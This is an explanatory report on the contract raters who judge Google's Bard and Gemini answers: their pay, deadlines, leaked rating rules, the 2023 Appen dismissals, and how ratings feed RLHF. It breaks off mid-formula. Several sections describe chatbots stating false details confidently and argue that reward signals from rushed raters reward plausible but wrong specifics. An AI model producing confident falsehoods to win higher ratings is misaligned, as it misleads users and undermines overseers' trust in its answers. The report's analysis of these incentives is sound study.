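# Google Bard and Gemini contractor raters: their working conditions, their instructions and what these imply about the chatbot's style

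## Who rates Google's chatbot answers and how ratings can reach a model

Google launched the chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and renamed it Gemini in 2024. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Google then trains the model further to make its answers more useful and safer. Raters do part of this work by judging the chatbot's answers against written guidelines, usually as employees of an outside contractor.

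Between 2023 and 2025, raters told reporters about deadlines of a few minutes, thin training and a December 2024 rule against skipping subjects they did not know. Alba (2023) wrote in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* that Bard would answer a question about pandas in zoos with "a surfeit of confidence". But when a user asks for an opinion, Google wants the chatbot to set out a range of views. The raters' working conditions can explain this style only if their judgements reach the model, so it matters who does the rating, what the raters produce and what Google does with it.

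### The products

Some of the raters' accounts concern Google Search, not the chatbot. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries shown above the ordinary search results. Google was already showing experimental AI features in search in May 2023, when Bard was new. Contract staff told Alba that they did not know where the answers on their screens came from, so a rater can describe a task accurately but be wrong about which product it was for.

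Google makes one set of Gemini models for the chatbot, which it calls Gemini Apps models, and another for software developers, which it calls Gemini API models. Both sets start from the same initial training and then diverge, so a measurement on a developer model is only indirect evidence about the chatbot.

### The chain of employers

According to *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025), contract staff have made up most of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company, since 2018. In 2023, the people who rated and wrote answers for Bard worked for companies that included Appen, a supplier of labelled data, and the consulting firm Accenture. Alba put their number in the thousands.

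GlobalLogic, a software engineering company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, began building its own team for Google in the same year. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) follows Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher who joined on 1 May 2023 among the first 25 "super raters". By that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week. It then turned to staffing agencies for more, and the workers they supplied had two companies between them and Google. Super raters usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate and earn $20 an hour or more. Generalist raters start at $16 for what Fraizer describes as the same kind of work. The Alphabet Workers Union counted about 1,800 people in the GlobalLogic group in February 2025. By May, after layoffs, about 1,400 remained.

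Google was also the largest customer of Scale AI, which sold it human-labelled training data. Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who said Google paid about $150 million in 2024 and planned to pay $200 million in 2025. Google prepared to leave Scale when its rival Meta took a 49% stake in the company. Scale's network included historians and scientists, and a single annotation could cost a client as much as $100. Google could therefore draw on specialists as well as hurried generalists, but the press accounts cover the generalists much better.

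Nobody outside Google knows how many people do this work. Shannon Wait, an organiser for the union, gave Fraizer an estimate of as many as 12,000 people working on Google's AI through seven to ten contractors. The list of contractors keeps changing. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) interviewed four people who train AI through Uber. Three of them had worked on Google projects, including Project Magi, which adds AI replies to search results.

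Google says the suppliers employ these workers and set their pay, hours and tasks. The US National Labor Relations Board ruled in January 2025 that Google was the joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified that decision in April. The contracting chain also limits what the workers can tell us about the chatbot's style. The contract staff who spoke to Alba had never heard from Google directly about their AI work and did not know where their feedback went. Their testimony is good evidence about deadlines, instructions and training, but not about what happened to a rating afterwards.

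Data workers elsewhere in the industry have similar complaints. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. More than half of the respondents who work to an estimated time per task felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Although the union was campaigning on these issues, the survey makes the accounts from Google's contractors more believable. It covers data work across the industry, however, and adds nothing about Gemini itself.

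### What the raters do

In the simplest task, a rater reads a user's prompt and a single reply from the chatbot, then marks the reply on a scale or against a checklist. Google's Gemini Team describes several versions of this task in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first Gemini models. In one, raters received a prompt, an answer and a list of the prompt's instructions, sometimes dozens, and marked whether the answer followed each one. In another, annotators checked the facts in each answer by hand.

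In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. One Appen worker, for instance, compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and rated them for helpfulness and relevance.

Other workers produce text. Levario both graded and rewrote answers at GlobalLogic, and Accenture staff wrote replies from scratch, including a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare. Engineers can use a score to judge how good an answer was, but a model can learn to imitate a rewritten answer, including its phrasing.

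Raters also flag harmful text. Rachael Sawyer, a subcontractor at GlobalLogic, told Fraizer about a project that trains Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material. Accenture's writers briefly reviewed obscene and offensive prompts for Bard.

### How human work enters a model

The first stage of training, on text from the web, books and code, needs no raters to judge answers. Raters come in at the stage that engineers call post-training. For the first Gemini models, *Gemini* sets out the following sequence:

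1. Google collects prompts that resemble what users ask. Some come from vendors, some from licensed sources, and models generate others.
2. For many of these prompts it obtains an example of a good answer. A human expert writes the example, or a model drafts it and a person may then revise or review it. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to produce similar answers.
3. Google then has several answers to the same prompt and asks raters for feedback, such as which answer they prefer. The records of their choices are preference data.
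4. A second model, the reward model, learns from the preference data to predict how highly people would rate an answer.
5. The chatbot's model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot's model towards answers that score highly. This last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The steps repeat. As the chatbot's model finds new ways to score well, Google collects more ratings and improves the reward model.

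Google has a practical reason to collect comparisons as well as written examples, because for many abilities it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate texts that somebody wrote or approved, whereas RLHF trains it to produce answers that people tend to prefer. If people prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model learns to score the fluent one higher.

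The reward model also applies the raters' preferences to answers they never saw. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) explain in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that a reward model learns from the pooled choices of many crowdworkers and can then score any piece of text. One careless rating among thousands therefore matters little, but a habit that most raters share, perhaps because they all work to the same deadline, does not average out. Outsiders can seldom check for such habits because, as Lambert and colleagues point out, companies have rarely released their reward models or tested them rigorously.

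Ratings can also determine which examples stay in the training data. When Google translated English examples into other languages for its developer models, at least three raters judged each translation, and Google kept it only if a majority found it accurate.

This sequence applies to Gemini 1.0. In mid-2023, Bard ran on an earlier model, PaLM 2, with an older post-training recipe that the technical report mentions only as a point of comparison. For later models, newfacade's notes in *Gemini 2.5* describe more reinforcement learning, more rewards that a computer can verify or a model can generate, and more use of the model itself for quality control. The notes are second-hand, but if they are right, human ratings may have supplied a smaller share of the training signal by 2025 than in 2023.

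### Ratings that measure

Google also uses ratings as evaluation data, which measure how good a model is without changing it. In a blind side-by-side evaluation, raters compare answers from two finished models without knowing which model produced which answer. Google converts each judgement into a number between −1.5 and 1.5, where zero means no preference, and averages the results. On a set of coding prompts, Gemini with the mid-sized Pro model scored 0.19 against the September 2023 version of Bard, a modest but clear preference for the newer system.

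A rater who picks the better of two answers may not be able to tell whether the choice will train a reward model or go into an average, because the work is much the same. This distinction is relevant to Google's statement, reported in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. However, Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* credits raters with helping to "train and test Gemini".

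In practice, measuring a model can also affect how it is trained. In its safety work, Google runs "assurance evaluations", in which a group outside the development team tests the model on data that the developers keep strictly separate from training. Only "high-level insights" go back to the developers. Development evaluations, by contrast, take place throughout training to improve the model. An engineer who learns from one that answers are too long can change the training examples so that the next model writes shorter answers, even though no individual rating was used to train it.

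### Indirect routes

Evaluation data can also affect what users read by helping Google choose which model to release. If raters prefer the more assured of two candidate models and Google releases it, users get the style the raters liked, even though the ratings trained neither model. According to the technical report, when Google added image understanding to the chatbot, it assembled a set of prompts so that human evaluation could inform "model comparison and selection". However, whole models differ in many ways at once, so style may not determine which one Google chooses.

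A second indirect route is through automatic raters, AI systems that score answers in place of a person. Google built models to imitate human preferences and used them to guide development and to monitor the chatbot once it was online. An automatic rater can judge far more answers than any workforce could, so if it learned from people who had no time to check facts, it would presumably repeat their judgements on a larger scale.

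Ratings might also affect how the chatbot selects a reply. According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, the chatbot drafts several versions of an answer, removes those that fail a safety check, ranks the rest by quality and shows the user the best. Google does not explain there how it calculates quality. If the score comes from a model trained on ratings, raters influence which draft the user sees without any change to the language model itself.

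### Assertiveness, hedging and calibration

"Confident but hedged" sounds like a contradiction, and the phrase in fact covers three separate traits.

Assertiveness means stating a claim without showing doubt, whether or not the claim is true. Google acknowledges that Gemini can produce inaccurate answers "confidently and convincingly", and gives the example of a title for a book that does not exist.

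Hedging means adding caveats, disclaimers or several viewpoints in place of one plain claim. Under Google's published approach, if a user asks whether North or South Dakota is the better state, Gemini should point out that people differ and offer a range of information. *Gemini* uses the word more narrowly, to mean acknowledging that a question cannot have an answer, for example because it rests on a false premise. That is closer to abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Deliberate training can greatly increase abstention. A developer version of Gemini Pro hedged correctly in the narrower sense in 0% of test cases without training aimed at factual accuracy, and in 69.3% at the end of post-training.

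Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds, or says it is, and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model expresses 90% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about ninety of them will be correct. A model that always sounds assertive is well calibrated if it is nearly always right, but not if it is right only 60% of the time. Calibration can only be measured across many answers, so a rater who sees one answer can tell whether it sounds sure or carries disclaimers, but not whether the model is well calibrated.

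A model can be assertive about facts and hedged about opinions because post-training teaches it to treat different kinds of prompt differently. Google's guidelines call for neutral answers based on authoritative facts where a consensus exists, and for multiple perspectives where it does not. Under this rule, the model's caution depends on the subject of the question, and the model does not have to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. It can therefore give a balanced account of a political dispute on which it has ample information, but state an obscure date flatly and incorrectly.

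Google lists ungrounded medical advice among roughly 20 types of harm that its safety training addresses, which could make the model more guarded about a drug dose than about a film's release year. Part of this training doesn't require raters' preferences. In one procedure, Google inserts versions of its content policy into a prompt, and a language model then revises candidate answers and chooses among them. For elections and similar controversies, the inserted text encourages the model not to take sides.

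## The Appen raters who wrote to Congress in 2023

In May 2023, a rater at the Australian company Appen warned two US senators that he and his colleagues had too little time to judge Bard's answers. Within six weeks, Appen had dismissed and then reinstated him and five other raters. Several of them spoke to reporters under their own names, which few of Google's contract raters have done.

### From search results to chatbot answers

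Appen's raters had worked on Google Search and its advertising for years before Bard existed. LAist's *Google's 'Ghost Workers' Are Demanding To Be Seen By The Tech Giant*, an NPR story from early 2023, describes how a rater might check that a search for "carrot cake recipe" brought up relevant results, or that an airfare ad did not appear beside news of a plane crash. Google said at least 10,000 people worldwide did this job.

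Google began shifting the Appen raters to Bard in February 2023, a month before the public launch, according to the Washington Post's *Raters helped train Google's AI. But after speaking out, they were fired* (2023). Workers who spoke to Alba said their first AI tasks came in January. The new work was harder to do quickly. A rater can often see at a glance whether a page suits a search for a recipe, but a chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, any of which could be wrong.

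Michelle Curtis, a rater from Idaho, told the Post that the change "felt very dramatic". She had already complained about time before Bard, saying at a February rally outside Google's headquarters that raters had to do more work in the same amount of time. The organising campaign CODE-CWA described the rally in *Google Raters Participated in Historic Action at Google HQ*.

### Stackhouse's letter

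Ed Stackhouse of North Carolina had been a Google rater for about ten years. On 15 May 2023 he wrote to Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee holding a hearing on AI the next day. The witnesses came from OpenAI, IBM and New York University, and none represented Google. Blumenthal submitted the letter for the hearing's official record, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

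Stackhouse wrote that raters who judge chatbots "are often not given enough time to evaluate longer responses". The Post also quoted his warning that the exploitation of raters could lead to "a faulty and ultimately more dangerous product". Alba later summarised this as a warning about speed, but Stackhouse was also complaining about pay and morale. His point about time is easier to assess, because a rater with three minutes can't fully check an answer that takes ten, however well the job pays. Low pay and poor morale may also make ratings worse, but Stackhouse offered no direct evidence that they did.

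Stackhouse explained the danger more fully in an interview with The Register. Meyer (2023), in *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*, reports his claim that a rater could have two minutes for something that would take 15 minutes to verify. Stackhouse feared that Bard would give bad advice about prescriptions or misrepresent historical facts, and that its answers would "sound so good" that people would believe them.

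Another summary of the interview, *Google Bard AI fact checker gives damning statement*, includes Stackhouse's examples of what raters would have to verify. For an answer about a company, they would have to check when the business started, what it made and who ran it. For an answer about a drug's side effects, they would have to check each one listed, and Stackhouse worried about getting one wrong.

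Stackhouse assumed that Bard's answers already sounded convincing, and argued that hurried raters would miss the false ones. He did not claim that raters had taught Bard to sound confident. If he was right, the deadlines help explain why some confident answers were wrong, but not where the confident tone came from.

### Five minutes on the Civil War

Curtis told the Post that a rater working on Bard could have five minutes to evaluate a detailed answer about the origins of the American Civil War, and that there was "no humanly possible way to do it".

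She did not say how long the answer was, so any estimate has to assume a length. Suppose it runs to 400 words and contains ten claims that a rater could look up, such as the date of Lincoln's election, the terms of the Missouri Compromise and the order in which the southern states seceded. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so reading the answer once takes about 1.7 minutes. Checking the claims takes another ten minutes at one minute each, which is quick for someone who has to type a search, open a page and find the right passage. The table shows how the total changes with the task.

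| Task | Reading (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer: 150 words, 4 claims | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Detailed answer: 400 words, 10 claims | 1.7 | 10 | 11.7 |
| The same detailed answer, when the rater already knows 6 of the claims | 1.7 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Two detailed answers side by side, with 15 different claims between them | 3.3 | 15 | 18.3 |

On these assumptions, five minutes is just enough for a short answer. In that time, a rater could read a detailed answer once and look up three of its ten claims, with almost no time left to choose a rating. The rater would have to judge the other seven from memory or by whether they sounded right. Even a rater who knew the period well would need more than five minutes.

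The estimate also leaves out the most difficult part of the job, which is judging whether an answer about the war's origins gives the right weight to slavery and to other causes, such as disputes over tariffs. No single search can confirm that. Curtis's complaint is therefore believable if the task was to check the whole answer.

The guidelines that leaked to Alba in July 2023 did not always require a thorough fact check, and Google said that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been assessing tone or presentation. Five minutes could be enough to assess those, but a rater who assesses only presentation may give a high mark to a well-written answer that is wrong.

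### The dispute over automated flagging

The raters also said that software penalised them for working slowly. Stackhouse told Alba that a type of AI flagged raters who took their time, and he and others said Appen's grading of their work seemed automated and hard to understand. Google disputed that AI automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and said Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba's request for comment.

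Two months later, Stackhouse repeated the claim in more detail in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023), which the Alphabet Workers Union released for a Senate forum on AI. He said an automated system could lock the account of a rater who took too long. The rater then had no paid work until somebody dealt with the problem, which could take days or weeks. Raters could "release" a task if its time limit was too short, but releasing too many could also lock their account.

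Both sides could be partly right. Raters could tell that an account had locked, but not whether an AI system or a simple timer had locked it, and Appen could have run a timer without Google's involvement. Google's denial is also weaker than it first appears, because Google said it did not review the raters' performance, which left only Appen able to settle the matter.

Whatever the mechanism, such lock-outs would discourage careful checking. A rater with three minutes for a ten-minute task could run over, release the task or submit a rating based on a partial check. Running over or releasing the task put future pay at risk. A hasty rating also carried some risk, because raters were graded against ratings that Google determined, according to a quality rater's opinion piece in Fortune (2024). But a rater who gave the expected rating would presumably pass, even without checking the facts. Stackhouse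 said that most raters rated as accurately as they could in the time they had.

It is also unclear who set the deadlines. Google's position was that this was up to its suppliers, but the rater in Fortune wrote that Google assigned the time limits, and the NPR story carried by LAist also describes assignments that came directly from Google. If Google set the limits, it decided how much accuracy to give up for speed, whereas if Appen set them, Google may not have known how little checking went into each rating.

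### Dismissal, reinstatement and the end of the contract

The raters had been campaigning over pay since 2022, before Bard existed. They earned roughly $10 to $13 an hour until January 2023, when Appen gave them their first raise, to between $14 and $14.50. Google's own standard for contractors required a minimum of $15 an hour and benefits such as health care. Appen capped the raters' week at 29 hours, and Google told NPR that its benefits rules applied only to people who were assigned to Google for at least 30 hours a week and had access to its corporate systems or campuses.

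On 31 May 2023, 16 days after Stackhouse's letter, Appen dismissed him, Curtis and four others, citing "business conditions". The workers found this hard to believe because, they told Alba, they had just received several emails offering bonuses to work longer hours on AI. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023) reports that they also received an unsigned non-disclosure agreement minutes before the dismissals.

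The union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board on 14 June. Its press release, *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), accused Google and Appen, as joint employers, of firing the six for protected activity, forbidding them to discuss the dismissals and threatening that wages might fall if they unionised. Google said it respected the workers' right to organise but that the matter was between them and Appen. Meyer noted that Google's reply to The Register did not address Stackhouse's warning about harm to users.

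Nine days after the filing, Appen told the six that they would return to work with back pay. This supports their account of the dismissals, since a company that had no work for them would have had little reason to take them back so soon. But the reinstatement was not a legal finding, and the board's docket, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), lists the charge but no ruling on it. The reinstatement also did not settle whether the raters had enough time to do their work.

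In April 2026 the NLRB ordered Google and Accenture to bargain, as joint employers, with a different group of contract workers. The ruling also allowed Google to challenge the union's certification in federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*.

In January 2024, Google told Appen that all their contracts would end on 19 March, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024). The union expected this to hurt at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada, and said Google provided about a third of Appen's revenue. It criticised the lack of severance pay and transparency, but did not describe the decision as retaliation for the letter. A week later the board received another charge against the two companies (2024), over "coercive rules".

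The raters' accounts describe Bard in 2023, so they are not evidence of how other contractors' staff worked on Gemini after Appen's contract ended in March 2024.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

Stackhouse and Curtis publicly described particular tasks and deadlines, at some disadvantage to themselves. They also had an interest in the outcome. The union wanted better pay and benefits, and a warning about dangerous AI was likely to get more attention from senators than a complaint about wages. Still, the raters had little to gain financially by exaggerating how short the deadlines were. Appen paid them by the hour and limited their hours, so longer deadlines would have made the work easier but would not have raised their pay much.

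Their figures are estimates. Stackhouse spoke of two minutes for a 15-minute check in June, and of two or three minutes for a ten-minute check in September, though he may have had different tasks in mind. By these figures, raters had roughly 13% to 30% of the time they needed. Nobody published a log of how long the tasks took. The best support comes from the documents Alba saw, which included deadlines as short as three minutes and did not depend on anyone's memory. In its reported replies, Google did not dispute the deadlines themselves.

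On 13 September 2023, eight members of Congress repeated the concern in a letter to Google and eight other AI companies, published by Senator Markey's office (2023). They asked whether each company had a process to ensure that workers had enough time per task for the product to be accurate. The letter adds little independent evidence. Its statement that workers "may have little time to assess an answer's safety" cites a social media post by the Alphabet Workers Union from the day after Stackhouse's letter, so it rests on the same source as the raters' own campaign.

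The raters, who could not see where their ratings went, cited no case of a false answer passing a rushed check and reaching a user. Google said it had other ways to improve accuracy, and it could have collected several ratings of each answer or discarded unreliable ones. The raters' only direct channel to Google was a comment they could leave on each task. If they used it to report that they had run out of time, Google could have given those ratings less weight, but the raters could not find out whether it did.

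## The Bard rating instructions reported in July 2023

On 12 July 2023, two months after Stackhouse wrote to the senators about deadlines, Bloomberg published details of the work raters had to complete within those deadlines. Alba's story draws on interviews with six current Google contract workers and on internal instructions that workers had shared with Bloomberg. Most of the workers withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs.

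Bloomberg linked to a copy of the instructions, but the press coverage quotes only a few passages. Alba quotes most of these, and Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* adds one more. These quotations are stronger evidence than a worker's memory of the rules, but they are also the passages journalists found most striking.

### Judging whether an answer helps

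Raters judged whether an answer was helpful using what Alba calls "six-point guidelines". She names three of the qualities they looked for: specificity, freshness of information and coherence. "Six-point" could mean six criteria or a scale with six grades. Google's comment that raters score on "a sliding scale" fits either reading.

Alba doesn't define the three qualities, but earlier Google instructions suggest what specificity might mean. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an older conversational model, reprints the form its crowdworkers used. If one speaker says "I love tennis" and the model replies "That's nice", the rater should mark the reply as not specific, because it would suit almost any remark.

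The instructions treated accuracy separately from specificity, freshness and coherence. Raters had to make sure that answers did not contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information", or anything harmful, offensive or overly sexual. They could look for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", and they did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness.

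Raters therefore had to reject inaccurate answers but look only for inaccuracies that were easy to find. That standard is reasonable for someone who knows the subject, but Bard's raters had no specific expertise in the subjects they assessed, which ranged from medication doses to state laws. A rater who has never read a state's tenancy law has little "current knowledge" to apply, and a quick search may turn up another state's rules.

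Raters using the LaMDA form also relied on common sense and did not have to do research, but they had to mark down a reply if it seemed factually wrong or if they were unsure. The published passages for Bard contain no such instruction. If a rater gave the benefit of the doubt to every claim they had no time to check, a plausible false answer would score as well as a true one.

In one task that Alba describes, a user asked for words made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. The answer listed 43 suggestions, beginning with "wagon" and then repeating "woke" until the end. The repetition is obvious, though "woke" is a valid word. The error in "wagon" is harder to see because a rater has to check the word against the letters to notice that there is no n, and a hurried rater may miss it.

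### Three minutes, and sometimes less

The documents included deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Alba gives no average.

Insider had reported even shorter limits that spring. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, which summarises the Insider story, raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Some said they guessed, especially on technical subjects they did not know. One described "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task", which is presumably an extreme case. The 60-second limit comes from what workers told Insider, while the three-minute limit appears in documents. The tasks did not name Bard.

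At the reading and checking speeds assumed for the Civil War answer, a rater with a three-minute limit could read a 400-word answer once and look up one of its ten claims, or read a 150-word answer and look up two of its four. With a 60-second limit, the same rater could not finish reading two 150-word answers, let alone check them.

The deadlines therefore gave raters enough time to follow the rule on fact-checking, at least on short answers, but not to check thoroughly, which the rule did not require. This makes it harder to blame careless workers for any errors that got through, because the instructions called for a quick judgement.

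### The Michael Jackson example

The guidelines included a sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" The answer mentioned that the singer starred in the film *Moonwalker* and gave its release date as 1983, but the film came out in 1988. The guidelines described the date as "verifiably incorrect" but "minor in the context of answering the question".

A rater could easily miss this mistake. Jackson first performed the moonwalk on television in 1983, so the date looks plausible to someone who half remembers his career.

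There is a good argument for treating such an error as minor. If an answer makes ten factual claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95^10), so about four in ten such answers would contain at least one mistake. If raters failed all of these, Google could not distinguish a good answer with one wrong date from an answer that was wrong throughout. The importance of an error also depends on the question. The date of *Moonwalker* matters little to someone who wants to know who Jackson was, but the same error would make the answer useless to someone who asked when the film came out.

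Neither Alba nor Popular Science reports the sample answer's score. An invented scale can show how well such an answer might do. On this scale, a rater awards up to five points each for specificity, freshness, coherence and accuracy, and deducts one point for a minor error and one specificity point for omitting a relevant detail.

| Answer about Jackson | Specificity | Freshness | Coherence | Accuracy | Total out of 20 |
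|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates the film to 1988 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Dates the film to 1983, and the rater notices | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Dates the film to 1983, and the rater does not notice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Leaves out the film | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 19 |

On this scale, an answer that includes the film with a wrong date never scores lower than one that leaves the film out, and it scores higher if the rater misses the mistake. Training on such scores would reward a model for including details even when they were likely to be wrong.

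Google could make errors more expensive, but that would have little effect if raters seldom found them. Let *g* be the points an answer gains from an extra detail, *p* the chance that the detail is wrong, *q* the chance that the rater notices, and *m* the points lost for an error that the rater notices. Adding the detail raises the expected score whenever

*g* > *p* × *q* × *m*.

Suppose the detail gains one point, has a 50% chance of being wrong, and loses four points if the rater catches the error. If the rater checks everything, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 points, so the answer scores better without the detail. If the rater has time to check only one claim in ten, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 points, and the detail is worth including. Because the deadline limits how much a rater can check, it could matter more than the size of the penalty.

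Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a former AI ethicist at Google, criticised the example when Alba showed how the guidelines treated it. She found it "troubling that the chatbot is getting main facts wrong", although the date of one film is hardly a main fact about Jackson. Her stronger objection was that the approach would make chatbots more likely to "look like they're giving details that are correct, but are not". An exact year suggests that somebody looked it up, and a reader cannot know that the guidelines treated it as unimportant.

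### Checking sentences against evidence

Besides judging helpfulness, the raters frequently had to determine whether an answer contained verifiable evidence, according to Alba. Popular Science describes one version of this task, in which the rater received a user's question, the chatbot's answer, and a few AI-generated "target sentences" with their sources. The document warned that the answers might often distort the evidence or add claims not found in it.

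Google researchers had already published a two-stage method for judgements of this kind in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Annotators first decide whether a sentence is understandable in its context. If it is, they consider whether a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the sentence. Neither Alba nor Popular Science connects the Bard task with this method, but the method helps to show what raters can and cannot detect in such a task.

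Checking a statement against its source can take more than matching words. In one example, a system states that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives his date of birth as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, but not his age, so the annotator has to do the subtraction before accepting the sentence. Another example gives the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the annotator has to add them up to confirm a total of 558.

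Checking answers against sources also takes time. In *HAGRID* (2023), a study of AI-written answers with citations, four specialist annotators judged whether each answer was informative and whether the quotes it cited supported its claims. The second judgment took three to five times as long as the first, because the annotators had to read every quote carefully, and the researchers could not afford to have all the answers checked. If a Bard rater needed one minute to decide whether an answer was informative, a similar check would have taken three to five minutes, at least as long as the shortest deadline. The *HAGRID* annotators also had at least a year's experience, whereas Bard's raters complained of minimal training.

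A sentence can pass this kind of check and still be false. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and treat source quality as a separate matter. If a web page gave 1983 as the date of *Moonwalker*, a sentence repeating that date would be attributable to the page. The method catches claims that a model has invented or distorted, but not errors it has copied from its source.

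This limitation matters most for medical questions. One example in the Bard instructions concerned Lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. According to Alba's Bloomberg story, the example discusses evidence that a rater could use to determine the right doses. Popular Science, however, reports that contractors had to judge whether Bard's own dosage recommendations were helpful and true. Alba's description is safer to rely on because Popular Science was reporting on the Bloomberg story.

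The difference affects how much medical knowledge the rater needed. Suppose a source gives one starting dose for most adults and a lower one for people who also take another drug. An answer that repeats only the first dose matches the evidence, so a careful rater with no medical training could approve it. To judge whether the answer is good advice, the rater has to know that the second group exists and that the omission could harm them. A pharmacist would probably notice the omission, but a generalist with three minutes might not, particularly if the extract left out the warning about the other drug.

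### Google's reply

Google said that some workers who were worried about accuracy may have been rating for something else, such as tone or presentation. It added that such ratings did not directly affect its models' output.

The reply is plausible. Large rating programmes often divide the work, and the instructions included both a helpfulness task with light fact-checking and an evidence task with sources supplied. If every answer went through both, letting raters skip a rigorous check in the helpfulness task would matter much less, but Google did not say whether this happened. In 2024 it repeated to Engadget that raters assess style and format as well as content.

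But Google's reply does not fit all of the quoted rules. Raters who judged helpfulness had to make sure that answers contained no inaccurate information, so accuracy was at least a small part of their job. The reply also covers only "some" workers and leaves open how many others were rating for accuracy under the same deadlines.

Rating tone separately from accuracy works only if Google keeps the two scores apart. A high tone score for a wrong answer does no harm if another score records the error. If Google combined the scores into a single measure of quality, or asked raters only which of two answers was better, a wrong answer could still be rated well because of its phrasing.

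Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, asked why one machine should provide both weather forecasts and advice about medication doses, and said that the people who had to improve it had "an impossible job". On her view, better guidelines would not solve the problem, because no rater can know enough to judge a product that answers questions about everything. Google could respond by sending medical answers to medical experts, and Scale AI's network of specialists shows that such labour could be hired. This would address her point about the raters' knowledge, but not her broader criticism that the industry exploits them.

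### Confidence and caveats in the rules

The published passages contain no instruction to reward confidence, or to reward or penalise caveats. The full instructions may contain one that the journalists did not quote. Such an instruction would be easy to write, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) included assertiveness as a separate item on its rating forms. Google confirmed in its reply that it collected ratings of tone, but did not say which tone it wanted.

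The quoted rules could still have influenced how sure Bard sounded. A rater might consider "the usual dose is 10 mg" more specific than "the dose varies, so ask your doctor" and score it higher. But a caveat can also add detail, such as which patients need a lower dose, and a rater could reasonably reward that. The ban on misleading information could even lower a confident answer's score, since presenting a disputed claim as settled is misleading, but only if the rater knows the claim is disputed.

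The evidence task instead favours answers that stay close to their sources, however certain the sources' wording is. If a source states a fact plainly, a chatbot that repeats it plainly will pass. If the chatbot adds that experts disagree, and the source doesn't mention any disagreement, a strict rater could mark the addition as unsupported.

Raters saw at least one answer that opened with a prominent disclaimer, "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. The raters did not know why the phrase had appeared, and Google told Alba that it did not train Bard on data from ChatGPT or from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. Under the published rules, a rater could either mark the answer down because its information was old or give it credit for telling the user so.

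The passages contain even less about how Bard handled opinions. The worker who compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care rated them for helpfulness and relevance, and Alba mentions no instruction to prefer the answer that presented more viewpoints.

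## The people who rewrote Bard's answers

The leaked rating rules contain no instruction about how sure Bard should sound, but in February 2023 Google asked its own employees to rewrite Bard's bad answers and told them what tone to use. Writers at Accenture had been answering prompts for Bard since January, and contractors at Scale AI later tried to make Google's chatbot better than OpenAI's ChatGPT. No report shows that Accenture's or Scale's workers received the published instructions on tone that Google gave its employees.

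### How a rewrite teaches style

Bard first ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, according to Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*. The paper *LaMDA* shows how training on examples differs from training on ratings. Suppose a user writes "What's up?" and the reply is "not much". If Google uses the exchange as an example, training makes the model more likely to write "not much". If Google uses it as a rated reply, a label such as "not interesting" follows the exchange, and the model learns to predict only the label. This can teach it to recognise a dull reply, but the rating doesn't include a livelier one for it to learn from.

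LaMDA used these predicted labels to choose among several candidate replies. It removed any that seemed unsafe and ranked the rest by

3 × *P*(sensible) + *P*(specific) + *P*(interesting),

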